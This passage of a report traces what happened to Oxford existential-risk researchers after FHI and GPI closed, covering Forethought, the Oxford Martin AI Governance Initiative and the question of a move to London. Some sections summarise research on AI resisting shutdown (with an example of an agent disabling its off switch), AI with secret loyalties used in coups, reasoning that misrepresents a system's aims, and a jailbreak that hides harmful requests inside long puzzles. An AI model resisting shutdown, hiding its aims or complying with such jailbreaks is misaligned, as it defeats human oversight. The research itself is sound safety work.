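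He co-edits that newsletter with Saad. Caviola, Saad and Millership (2025) announced it in *Digital Minds Newsletter* less than five months after GPI closed. Saad was still an editor in 2026, so he has stayed in the field, though his employer is unknown.

At DeepMind, Bales works on some of the same questions with a colleague, Iason Gabriel. The newsletter's *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI* describes a 2026 paper in which they ask how a society should decide what to do about AI systems when its members deeply disagree about whether they are conscious. They recommend continuing public deliberation, because people may be able to agree on how to treat AI without agreeing on what it is. A company that sells AI has a commercial interest in the answer, and a university institute would have been a more neutral place to write such a paper.

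Former colleagues also still argue with one another. Bales published *Against Willing AI Servitude* (2025) while at GPI. In a recent paper listed on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, Mogensen argues against the case for thinking it wrong to create sentient AI servants who are happy to serve. He thinks we are still right to be disturbed by the prospect, because the arrangement conveys something demeaning about the servants' status.

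### AI agents that accept shutdown

Thornley continued his work on the shutdown problem at MIT. The problem is how to ensure that a capable AI agent never resists being switched off. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it can't pursue that goal once it is off.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length but has no preference between a longer one and a shorter one. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent will do as well as it can at each possible length while ignoring how its actions affect when it is likely to be shut down.

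In a simple example, an agent earns £10 if someone switches it off after a day and £100 if nobody does, and the two outcomes are equally likely. It can pay £5 to disable the switch. An ordinary agent that maximises its expected earnings will pay, because a certain £95 is better than an average of £55. Thornley's agent compares £5 with £10 if it runs for a day, and £95 with £100 if it runs for longer. Paying is worse in both cases, so it doesn't disable the switch. It still has a reason to work hard, because it prefers £100 to £90 when the running time is the same.

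The agent in this example refuses to disable the switch only because doing so costs money. If some action both disabled the switch and earned a little extra at every length, POST alone would give the agent no reason to avoid it. Thornley's solution therefore depends on resistance nearly always requiring the agent to give up something it values, which is plausible but not guaranteed. It also depends on developers being able to train these preferences into real systems reliably, which no proof can settle.

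Thornley began this work at GPI and last revised the paper in July 2026. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *Elliott Thornley*, he calls his approach "constructive decision theory" because he uses the theory to design agents, not only to judge their choices. He still works with people from Oxford. His EA Forum page includes a November 2025 post with Saad on using gaps in an AI system's preferences to discourage it from copying itself, and a June 2026 post with Forethought on AI systems that avoid risk.

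### No successor yet

GPI's mailing list was meant for news of a venture that would continue the institute's mission, but no such venture is publicly known. Cambridge Digital Minds, whose founder came from GPI, has taken up one of GPI's subjects but has no evident plan to work on population ethics or economic growth.

GPI's former researchers no longer have a single place for philosophers, economists and psychologists. Most can do their own research where they are now. It is less clear who would pay for the workshops, the summer fellowship and the trainees. A philosophy department would have little reason to organise such programmes for economists. GPI left its research agendas in all three subjects online, and many of their questions are still open.

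## Forethought: a new research group in Oxford outside the university

Forethought is a nonprofit research group in Oxford that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Its research is probably the closest to FHI's old work on macrostrategy of any organisation founded since FHI closed. It is much larger than Bostrom's new organisation and, unlike FHI and GPI, has never been part of the university.

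### A new project in an old company

Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded Forethought in mid-2024. According to its launch post on the EA Forum, the group began with a large collection of draft documents, which led to a series of seminars and then to an organisation. The post appeared on 11 March 2025, the same day as a major paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse.

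The founders reused the legal entity of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. MacAskill had set up the foundation in 2018 as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it worked closely with GPI, according to the EA Forum encyclopaedia entry *Forethought Foundation*. Open Philanthropy once recommended a grant of £278,488 for the foundation's work promoting academic research on global priorities. The foundation shut down in 2024.

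When a reader asked whether the foundation still existed, Sidhu-Brar, the new group's director of operations, replied that in most senses it did not. Its fellowships and public presence had ended, and the continuity was mainly legal and administrative. The founders considered Forethought a new project. By their own estimate, they had gone through about 500 names without finding one they liked better than the old one.

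Forethought started a few months after FHI closed and about a year before GPI did. MacAskill was still listed on GPI's last staff page, so he had a post there when he helped found Forethought. GPI's closure can't have prompted the founding unless the founders saw it coming. FHI's closure may have made the need for Forethought more obvious, but none of the four founders is known to have been on FHI's staff in 2024.

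### Who works there

In November 2026, Forethought's *About us* page listed 14 staff, nine of them in research posts. A year earlier, the group had nine people, including six researchers. The table groups the current staff by where they worked before, based mainly on the profiles on Forethought's website.

| Earlier employer | Staff in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| FHI or GPI | Rose Hadshar, William MacAskill |
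| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Hazel Browne, Tom Davidson |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Amrit Sidhu-Brar, Mia Taylor, Stefan Torges |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Max Dalton |
| Elsewhere | Zach Stein-Perlman, James Tillman, Linch Zhang |
| Not traced | John Bridge, Jessica McCurdy, Lexi Scholefield |

Only two of the 14 certainly worked at either institute. MacAskill, a co-founder of GPI, was an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford before he joined Forethought, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill*. Hadshar had been a project manager at FHI but then spent three years as a contractor in AI governance, according to Forethought's *Rose Hadshar*.

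Two more of the 14 staff may have past ties to FHI. On The Org, a website of company organisation charts, *Max Dalton* lists FHI among Dalton's past employers, and *Stefan Torges* lists Torges as a visiting fellow at FHI in early 2020 and a research affiliate after that. Neither man's Forethought profile mentions FHI, so this is weak evidence. Even if both entries are right, ten of the 14 have no known history at FHI or GPI. At least as many of the staff came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, as are confirmed to have come from the two Oxford institutes.

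The institutes are better represented among Forethought's outside contributors than on its staff. Toby Ord, who was at FHI until it closed, is a research affiliate, though his main job is still at the university, according to Forethought's page *Toby Ord*. Elliott Thornley, formerly of GPI and now at MIT, wrote a paper with MacAskill on making AI systems risk-averse. Philip Trammell, once a GPI affiliate, co-wrote a supplement to one of MacAskill's essays.

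Moorhouse and Owen Cotton-Barratt work with Forethought more loosely than they did with FHI. Moorhouse went from FHI to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and then to Forethought, according to Forethought's page *Fin Moorhouse*. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard still introduced him as a Forethought research fellow for an event in April 2026, but he is not on the November list. He has continued to write papers for the group, including one on whether the first country to industrialise space could lock everyone else out.

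Owen Cotton-Barratt, who resigned from FHI in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom's management, is listed as a research consultant on his Forethought page. Between March 2025 and April 2026 he co-wrote nine articles for the group, most of them about using AI to help people reason and cooperate. He wrote seven of the nine with Lizka Vaintrob, who was a Forethought researcher for at least part of that time. By April 2026 he was also consulting for the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with AI risk, according to the notes to Forethought's podcast.

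Judged by its people, Forethought is only partly a successor to the two institutes. None of its staff is known to have come directly from FHI when the university closed it. Most of the FHI alumni associated with Forethought had left FHI years earlier and worked elsewhere in between.

### FHI's questions, with AI at the centre

At its launch, Forethought named FHI and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team as its two models. Davidson and others on that team had written long reports on when advanced AI might arrive. *Donate*, Forethought's fundraising page, adds GPI and notes that all three are gone. One supporter quoted there calls Forethought "a spiritual successor" to FHI and the Open Philanthropy team. The supporter is recommending Forethought to donors and so is not neutral, but the group's research does support the comparison.

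Forethought's launch post included four principles that could have come from FHI. The group wanted to stay small, be open to "weird" ideas, give researchers intellectual autonomy, and write mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government. In *Careers*, Forethought tells applicants that it takes seriously the simulation hypothesis, which Bostrom worked on at FHI, and nanotechnology, which Drexler worked on there. It also invites research on the ownership of deep space and on acausal trade, a theory of how agents who can never communicate might cooperate by predicting each other's choices.

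A paper by Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor shows how far this openness goes, since probably no other employer in Oxford would now fund work on its subject. Delaney and Taylor consider a future in which people send probes to distant stars and each new society governs itself. A society millions of light-years away could start a war of expansion, or create suffering on an enormous scale, and nobody could punish it in time. They therefore develop the idea of putting a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe to enforce a few universal rules and copy itself into any probe the new society sent out. They also discuss the danger that one mistake in its design would be repeated everywhere and for ever.

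But Forethought studies a narrower range of subjects than FHI did. FHI had biologists, technical AI safety researchers and philosophers who wrote about human enhancement, while nearly all of Forethought's work starts from the arrival of very capable AI. Even the research on space assumes that AI will make rapid industrial growth possible. Forethought also pays more attention than FHI did to what happens after publication. Torges, the head of strategic initiatives, looks for people in companies and think tanks who can put the group's proposals into practice.

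Forethought resembles GPI less. GPI tried to interest other academics in its questions and published in their journals, whereas Forethought mostly publishes reports on its own website. The main thing it has kept from GPI is an interest in what is worth doing on the largest scale. In his *Better Futures* essays of August 2025, MacAskill argues that longtermists have concentrated on avoiding catastrophe and neglected the quality of the futures in which humanity survives.

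A calculation shows why that might matter. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but the average future if it survives is only a tenth as good as the best possible one. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10 per cent, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent. The second task could still be the worse use of effort if nobody knows how to make progress on it, and people disagree far more about what a very good future is than about whether extinction is bad.

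Forethought's researchers may also disagree too little about what the future will look like, a weakness Sandberg suspected at FHI. In a comment collected in *All of Lizka's Comments + Replies*, Vaintrob wrote that most work at Forethought involved some deference to "a fairly narrow cluster" of views about AI. Dalton agreed that most of the team held similar views, but doubted that deference was the reason. Forethought was hiring at the time and wanted people with other perspectives.

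### A century of progress in a few years

MacAskill and Moorhouse's launch-day paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, best explains why the group exists. It starts from the possibility that AI systems able to do research will produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Forethought's *Our research* summarises the paper along with more than 80 other pieces.

The expected cause is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which then produces better AI systems. In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson examined whether better software alone could drive this loop, without more chips. The answer depends on how fast good ideas run out. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If efficiency less than doubles,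 each doubling takes longer and the explosion dies out. Eth and Davidson think the evidence makes acceleration possible, even though training a new system takes months and experiments use a lot of computing power.

Ord has since argued against the most extreme version, in which progress heads towards infinity at a fixed date. That would require the time for each trip round the loop to shrink quickly towards zero, which he thinks is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. A slower explosion could still be faster than exponential growth.

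Such an explosion would leave governments little time to adjust. About 30 years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. If technology had moved ten times faster, diplomats would have had about three years to reach the same agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a series of such problems, which they call "grand challenges": new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, races to seize resources in space, and digital beings whose interests may count morally. Each would require decisions that are hard to reverse, and these decisions would come in quick succession.

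MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these problems can't all be left to later AI systems, even though those systems should be much better at solving them, partly because the help may come too late. Advice on sharing out the resources of the solar system is of little use once somebody has taken them, and a dangerous weapon may be developed before the AI that could have helped to control it. They conclude that aligning AI systems, or getting them to pursue the goals people intend, is only part of the preparation, and that some of the rest has to start now.

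A year later, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposed some specific preparations. The first was an independent organisation to test the character of AI systems, including whether they refuse the right requests, and to hold developers to their own published standards. Such an organisation would be useful even if AI progress turned out to be fairly slow. The value of planning how to divide the solar system depends much more on an intelligence explosion happening, and on people today being able to guess what it will involve.

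### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar published in April 2025, examines one grand challenge in detail. Seizing a country by force has always required the help of many people, some of whom may refuse. The report argues that advanced AI could remove that check, so that a very small group or even one person could take over an established democracy.

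The paper describes three ways this might happen. A head of government or military leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader personally. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and then join a coup after the army deploys them. Or a few senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until they were strong enough to take power.

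Their safeguards for AI developers match these dangers fairly closely. They say companies should make and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties so that no small group has a monopoly on them. Governments should adopt principles for their own use of AI and supervise the leading projects more closely. Governments should also buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that secret loyalties in one company's AI cannot spread through the whole army.

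The audit is probably the weakest of these safeguards, because ordinary testing does not reveal a well-made secret loyalty. Forethought recognises this, and its plans for 2026 included helping others to research ways of detecting such loyalties. Sharing the best systems protects against a monopoly but gives more people access to abilities they might misuse, which is a serious concern if the same systems can help to design a biological weapon. A government could limit this problem by sharing access with courts, legislators and auditors instead of the public.

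A company's internal rules also do little to restrain a government. In a later article, Torges pointed out that companies cannot police how an army or intelligence service uses AI, and that legislatures mostly can't see that use. He suggested laws on government use of AI, oversight by other branches of the state, and separate behavioural rules for AI systems built for governments.

Forethought says the careers organisation 80,000 Hours named its research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems, which puts extreme concentration of power second. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, so its judgement is not fully independent. Forethought also says it advises staff at leading AI companies on the risks it has identified, but it doesn't name the companies or say what they have changed.

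### Losing control slowly

Some researchers worry more about "gradual disempowerment" than about a coup. In this scenario, people lose influence bit by bit because AI systems take over their roles in the economy, government and culture. Unlike a coup, this doesn't require anyone to plan it. Each employer or ministry may find that AI does a job better, until people no longer matter enough for institutions to serve them.

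A commenter on the launch post asked whether Forethought would work on preventing this. A team member replied that the subject was definitely in scope and that Davidson and Moorhouse were quite worried about it, but gave three reasons for being less convinced that it was worth the effort. First, people would probably see the worst cases coming and act, especially with AI to advise them. Second, the more likely cases might be strange rather than bad. Third, where the outcome was bad, changing the course of history would be very hard.

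Another comment in the exchange rejected the first reason, on the grounds that many people were not seeing the problem and that seeing it would not be enough, because it arises from social dilemmas. This is a good point, since if every country would be safer with less automation but each fears falling behind, all of them may understand the danger and automate anyway. The comment also suggested that a problem can be intractable now and still deserve the work needed to make it tractable. Whether that applies here depends on how bad the more likely cases are, which neither side discussed much.

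The team member conceded that the more one worries about gradual disempowerment, the stronger the case for having a single international project build advanced AI instead of competing companies and countries. MacAskill published a series on this idea in January 2026. Such a project would weaken the pressure to compete, but it would also put the most powerful systems in one place, the danger the report on coups warns about.

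### Private money

At its launch, Forethought had enough money to last until about March 2026, all of it from two wealthy donors. It was looking for another $1 million to $2 million so that it would have two years of funding and depend less on those donors. A commenter asked why it did not name the donors, given how common conflicts of interest are in AI, and got no reply in the thread.

By late 2025, Forethought had enough money to cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026. It sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), which set out two scenarios for the following year.

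| | Basic budget | Expansion budget |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2026 | $4.1m | $5.1m |
| Full-time equivalent staff | 12.93 | 16.02 |
| Extra money needed to reach June 2027 | $2.4m | $3.9m |

Each budget works out to nearly $320,000 per full-time post, including programmes and overheads. The basic budget is about a third of what GovAI spent in 2025 and about ten times the known grants to Bostrom's Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

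Forethought advertised research posts in October 2025 and expected to hire at least three people. It has since grown to 14 people, although Moorhouse and Avi Parrack, who worked on space, are no longer on the staff list. *ForeWord*, the group's newsletter, described Parrack as a former researcher in November 2026. In the summer of 2026 Forethought advertised for an operations associate or manager, with a deadline of 16 August. This growth and hiring suggest that the appeal brought in a good part of the money, but no total is public.

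Forethought is funded differently from the groups it resembles. FHI, GPI and GovAI all relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has endorsed Forethought and recommends it to other donors, as does Longview. But Good Ventures, a foundation that supplies much of the money Coefficient directs, has decided that Forethought does not fit its preferences for now. Dalton explained this in the forum discussion of Forethought's appeal, adding that he could not speak to the foundation's reasons. He thought the group was a good bet for donors, but "a high variance bet".

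That leaves private individuals, some of whom work for AI companies. Their donations pose a risk for Forethought because several of its main proposals would restrict the donors' employers. Sidhu-Brar has said that Forethought is happy to take such donations and monitors their share of its income. GovAI avoids part of this problem by refusing money from private companies, though that is not the same as refusing donations from their employees.

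### Tuesdays in Oxford

Forethought prefers its researchers to work from its offices in Oxford or Berkeley, California, where it uses a shared workspace called Constellation. It also allows remote work, and expects to be able to sponsor a British or American visa for most research posts. It may have a stronger preference for one location for some jobs.

Forethought wants researchers who live near Oxford, including those in London, to come to its Oxford office on Tuesdays for seminars and open-ended discussion. Ideally, those who live farther away would visit about once a quarter and join seminars by video when they can, once or twice a week at 8 a.m. Pacific time (usually 4 p.m. in Oxford). The group will negotiate these terms for remote researchers if it finds the right person.

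Forethought holds a weekly seminar day, which restores some of the chance conversation that Sandberg remembered from FHI. It also takes visiting fellows, one of whom, Linch Zhang, has since joined the research staff. Its staff mentor beginners through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, but Forethought offers newcomers nothing as generous as FHI's Research Scholars Programme.

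## Existential-risk research that stayed inside the University of Oxford

When Oxford closed FHI, it said that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work, and they have continued some of it. Research on AI governance is doing well at Oxford, research on AI safety has grown, and Toby Ord still studies existential risk as a whole. Most of FHI's other subjects have no obvious research group there.

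Most of the existential-risk research that continues at Oxford is done at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research centre in the Oxford Martin School. The School and FHI both began with a gift from James Martin in 2005.

### A centre older than the closure

The Oxford Martin School launched the Initiative on 4 September 2023, together with programmes on critical metals and climate policy. According to its *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023), the Initiative would "anticipate the risks of AI" and help decision-makers develop national and international regulation. FHI was still open, so the Initiative was not set up to replace it after the closure, and nothing published connects the decision to launch the Initiative with the decision to close FHI.

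Robert Trager and Maike Osborne co-direct the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Trager, who studies international relations, was in GovAI's core team when it left FHI. He is also a senior research fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, according to the Initiative's *Robert Trager*. Osborne, a professor of machine learning, became known with the economist Carl Benedikt Frey for predicting that computers could take over almost half of all jobs. In 2015 she joined the Oxford Martin School's programme on technology and employment, according to the Initiative's *Maike Osborne*.

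In April 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative listed 61 people, of whom 10 had staff titles and 14 were doctoral students. The other 37 were affiliates, visiting fellows and advisers, many with jobs elsewhere. One of the visiting fellows was Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder.

The ten people listed include Ben Garfinkel as a "postdoctoral researcher", but he has not returned to the university. The Oxford Martin School's page *Ben Garfinkel* gives him the same title and describes him as the director of GovAI. His listing is probably a formal affiliation, so the Initiative's real staff numbered about nine. Of these, only Ord is known to have been at FHI when it closed, and he had joined the School by November 2024.

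### On better terms with the university

FHI's engineers and biologists belonged to a philosophy faculty that saw little merit in much of their work. The School, by contrast, exists to bring disciplines together, and more than 200 academics work there in interdisciplinary teams. Osborne was already a professor and a college fellow when the Initiative began, whereas Bostrom had built FHI largely apart from ordinary academic life. The Initiative also works on subjects officials are already dealing with, such as technical standards and the European Union's rules for AI.

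The Initiative's researchers also teach, which FHI's did not have to do. Fazl Barez, who leads its technical work, has taught a new course on AI safety in the Department of Engineering Science. The course drew a larger audience than expected, according to the *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025).

In autumn 2025 the Initiative welcomed two postdoctoral researchers and seven doctoral students. In 2026 it advertised another postdoctoral post and paid for a programme officer in Engineering Science. The university also seems glad to be associated with the Initiative, and listed it as part of its work on AI when announcing a new chair for its AI research (University of Oxford, 2025).

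The contrast between the Initiative and FHI makes it plausible that the Initiative has lasted because it fits the university better, but no source establishes this, and the university has not explained why it treats the two differently. The Initiative is also only three years old. FHI was secure at that age, and GPI closed after seven years despite being quite conventional.

A place in the School does not guarantee that a programme will last either. The Oxford Martin School (2025) chose four new programmes from more than 60 ideas in October 2025, and its list of former programmes is long. Like FHI, the Initiative also relies on short contracts. The TSG Lab's *Vacancies* page advertised the 2026 postdoctoral post for two years, at £49,119 to £58,265 a year, and the University of Oxford's *Programme Officer* (2026) offered a three-year contract.

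The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's largest known grant comes from FHI's main funder. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* records £4,251,555 over four years from March 2025, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. That is about a third of what Open Philanthropy promised FHI in 2018. The money is for a technical AI governance programme, which pays for students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics. It runs out in 2029, when the Initiative's position will be easier to judge.

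### How to check a treaty on AI

Researchers at Oxford still study one of FHI's questions, how rival states could agree to limit dangerous AI. In July 2025 the Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by the doctoral student Ben Harack. According to his Lawfare page, Harack is mainly interested in whether AI could trigger a world war and how to prevent that.

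Suppose two states are considering an agreement not to train AI systems above a certain size. Both would be safer if both complied, but each could gain an advantage by cheating in secret. If neither can check on the other, both have a reason to cheat or not to sign. Inspecting each other's data centres would help, but the inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. The states therefore need a way to verify compliance that reveals very little else. The report analyses several possible agreements and how states could verify each one.

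In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that arms negotiators once had the idea of solving this kind of problem by sawing weapons in half with a huge circular saw, in view of the other side's spy planes. AI is harder to deal with, because people can copy software and a chip looks the same from outside whatever it is computing. Two of the Initiative's papers from April 2026 are about the hardware, one on making chip manufacturing verifiable and the other on fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips, without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

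This research is directly relevant to existential risk if a race between states is one of the more likely causes of a catastrophe. Much of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's other work is only loosely related to existential risk. Its *Publications* page lists 49 items from July 2023 to November 2026, on topics such as AI summits, the role of investors, and how poorer countries can get access to computing power. On its international governance page, the Initiative gives its main themes as sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and preventing war. The Initiative is best described as an AI policy centre that works on existential risk part of the time.

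### Ord on not knowing when

Ord has kept closer to FHI's old agenda. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Dr Toby Ord*, he studies humanity's long-term future and the risks that "threaten to destroy our entire potential", a phrase close to FHI's definition of existential risk.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) asks how people should plan given that nobody knows when AI will transform the world. He means, roughly, AI that could take over if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He argues that we should spread our expectations over many years, because well-informed experts disagree and most are themselves very uncertain. His own median was 2038, with an 80 per cent range from three to a hundred years away.

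Even people known for expecting advanced AI soon give wide ranges for when it will arrive. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything was 2030. But Ord points out that Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28 per cent chance of its arriving in the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after, and 24 per cent later than that. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong.

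Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI. He worries that people already working on AI risk may be focusing too much on that possibility and neglecting projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field or completing a doctorate. The Initiative itself trains students, and a doctoral student who started in autumn 2025 should finish in about 2029. The chance that transformative AI comes first is only about 10 per cent on Ord's forecast and nearer 30 per cent on Kokotajlo's. The training looks worthwhile on either forecast, unless work done before 2029 matters far more than work done later.

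This is macrostrategy of the kind FHI did, but Ord has also moved towards his new colleagues' interests. Some regulation applies only to AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he argued that such thresholds become less useful if developers improve a system by giving it more computing power each time someone uses it. In later essays he suggested that growth in the computing power used for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, might soon level off. Even if it did, AI could still improve in other ways.

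### The technical groups

Barez also leads the Technical Safety and Governance (TSG) Lab in Engineering Science, with Trager as its other principal investigator. At least five of the 12 people listed by the lab are also on the Initiative's list. Oxford doctoral students can work there with funding from the Initiative's technical programme.

The lab studies what happens inside AI systems. Many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor might hope to catch dangerous plans by reading it. Barez and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that this written reasoning can misrepresent how a system reached its answer.

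In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), the Initiative's researchers tested whether longer reasoning makes a system safer, as earlier work had suggested. When they hid harmful requests among long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving, four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic complied with 94 to 100 per cent of the requests in a standard test set. The experiment is about people misusing AI, so it provides little evidence about whether a system would deceive its developers of its own accord. The first paper is more relevant to that danger, because supervisors who trust the written reasoning could miss a system's real aims.

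Barez sees a connection with existential risk. In the Future of Life Institute's *Fazl Barez*, he says he wants to understand failures that could lead to a loss of control, including systems that hide their actions. The same methods would help a company that only wanted a more reliable product.

Osborne goes further, calling AI "a real existential threat" in her Future of Life Institute profile, *Maike Osborne*. She founded the Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford to work out how much anyone can know about an AI system from limited tests. The lab is named after Bayesian inference, a method for revising probabilities as evidence arrives. Osborne is especially interested in whether, and how soon, people could tell that AI systems had begun to speed up their own improvement. Some AI companies have promised to take precautions once their systems reach a certain level of ability. Osborne points out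 that such a promise can be no more reliable than the monitoring used to decide whether a system has reached that level. Her research directly concerns existential risk, though the profile describes its aims and not its results.

### The Institute for Ethics in AI

Carina Prunkl, one of FHI's first Research Scholars, joined the university's Institute for Ethics in AI in October 2020, long before FHI closed. It is unclear whether she is still there.

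The Institute for Ethics in AI brings philosophers together to study AI, but existential risk does not seem to be a main concern. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer was its head of technical engagement for several years. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy introduced him as working on how machines could make moral decisions. He also studied the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about how someone who may have woken more than once should judge the odds of a coin toss. Bostrom has written on the same puzzle, so Conitzer's work overlapped somewhat with FHI's more abstract interests. Conitzer left in 2025, according to the Institute's *Former team and associate members (2025/26 academic year)*.

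The Institute also contains a Human-Centered AI Lab, where Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture in 2026. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 458* that the talk was about how to deal with AI's success as a technology. A single guest lecture does not amount to a research programme, and the Institute is better seen as a neighbour of FHI than as its successor.

### Subjects without a home

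All 49 publications on the Initiative's list are about AI. None of the titles mentions engineered pandemics, nuclear war, digital minds, human brain emulation or the long-run limits of civilisation. The list of staff writing is incomplete, since it omits Ord's essays, but the staff profiles and the lab's description of its work don't mention these subjects either.

Some biosecurity research continues at Oxford. Janvi Ahuja, a doctoral student affiliated with the Initiative, models the spread of dangerous pathogens. In November 2025, 19 months after FHI closed, the newsletter still listed her as partly based there. The Oxford Martin School also started a programme in 2024 on using digital tools well and ethically during a pandemic (*New programmes focus on AI threats, ‘second-life’ EV batteries*, 2024), but neither this programme nor Ahuja's work amounts to a team like FHI's.

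Hilary Greaves and Teruji Thomas, both formerly of GPI, still work on the ethics of the far future at Oxford. Nobody in the groups described here is known to study brain emulation, advanced nanotechnology or how far a civilisation could spread through space. Someone in another department may well do so, but Oxford no longer has a group that would hire a person to study these topics.

Ord is free to work on such questions himself. In September 2025 he published *Evaluating the Infinite*, on how to compare infinite amounts of value. It appears among his articles on Forethought's website, but not on the Initiative's list.

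## Did the weight shift from Oxford to London?

A shift from Oxford to London could mean that researchers moved, that new organisations chose London over Oxford, or that London grew faster. Showing that researchers moved requires named people who held an Oxford job and then a London one. If the closures caused those moves, their dates should roughly match. An organisation's choice of London shows a preference only if Oxford was a realistic alternative, which rules out government bodies that need to be near ministers. Headcounts are enough to show that London grew faster, since it could have overtaken Oxford without anyone moving.

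Judging by published counts, London now appears to have more people working on AI risk than Oxford does, but hardly any of them are known to be there because FHI or GPI closed.

### Where 38 former staff went

Published sources give a later job for 38 people who worked at FHI or GPI. Sixteen were FHI researchers and scholars who left one by one, and 15 came from GPI. The other seven were also at FHI: Ben Garfinkel and Georg Arndt, now at GovAI; Allan Dafoe, at Google DeepMind; Jade Leung, in government; Rose Hadshar, at Forethought; Toby Newberry, at Bostrom's Macrostrategy Research Initiative; and Owain Evans. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post, lists a three-person research group, Truthful AI, under Evans's name.

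| Employer | Oxford | London | Cambridge | San Francisco Bay Area | Elsewhere | City not known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University or academic centre | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Independent research organisation or think tank | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| AI company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Government | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Funder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
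| Total | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 38 |

The table lists each person once, in the city of their main job. Toby Ord therefore counts as a university researcher, although he is also a Forethought affiliate. A Forethought researcher who lived in Berkeley and came to Oxford once a quarter would count under the Bay Area. Nothing published places any of the table's four Forethought people in the Bay Area, so all four are under Oxford, which may overstate Oxford's count. Dafoe and Adam Bales are under "city not known" because Google DeepMind has offices in several countries.

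Oxford's lead over London is uncertain. Carina Prunkl and Ondrej Bajgar are counted in Oxford because of plans they made in 2020, and Fin Moorhouse is no longer on Forethought's staff list. Without those three, Oxford has six people. The same standard would remove only Xavier Tierney, who went to London for a master's degree in 2020, from London's count. London would then also have six if Dafoe and Bales both work at DeepMind's London headquarters.

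Enough people are missing from the count to reverse the result. At least 24 other named people, 18 from FHI and six from GPI, have no traceable later job. With the nine whose city is unknown, at least 33 people can't be placed. If five more of them work in London than in Oxford, London is ahead. The missing people probably lean towards London, because universities publish staff lists and AI companies and government departments mostly don't. People in California would be undercounted for the same reason.

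The table also leaves out GPI's 14 predoctoral alumni, who always expected to move on. Including them would add two people to London, two to the Bay Area and one to Oxford, based on the list in the institute's *History of GPI*.

Seventeen researchers are known to have been at FHI when it closed or on GPI's last staff page, and this narrower count is more useful for judging the closures themselves. Three are still in Oxford (Ord, William MacAskill and Teruji Thomas). Four went to Stockholm, Cambridge, Massachusetts and Perth. Nobody has traced the other ten to a city, and Bales is the only one of them with an obvious reason to be in London.

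The people who did reach London took other routes. Garfinkel and Arndt went when GovAI moved its office, Leung had left FHI years before it closed, and Cassidy Nelson joined a think tank she already knew. GovAI's staff did move from Oxford to London, but there is very little evidence of a broader move.

### Organisations that had a choice

GovAI is the clearest case of an organisation that preferred London, since it could have looked for a bigger office in Oxford instead of moving to King's Cross. It had about 30 staff at the start of 2025, the year it moved. FHI probably had fewer than 20 when it closed, and GPI's last staff page listed 16 researchers, so GovAI's move took nearly as many jobs out of Oxford as the two closures did.

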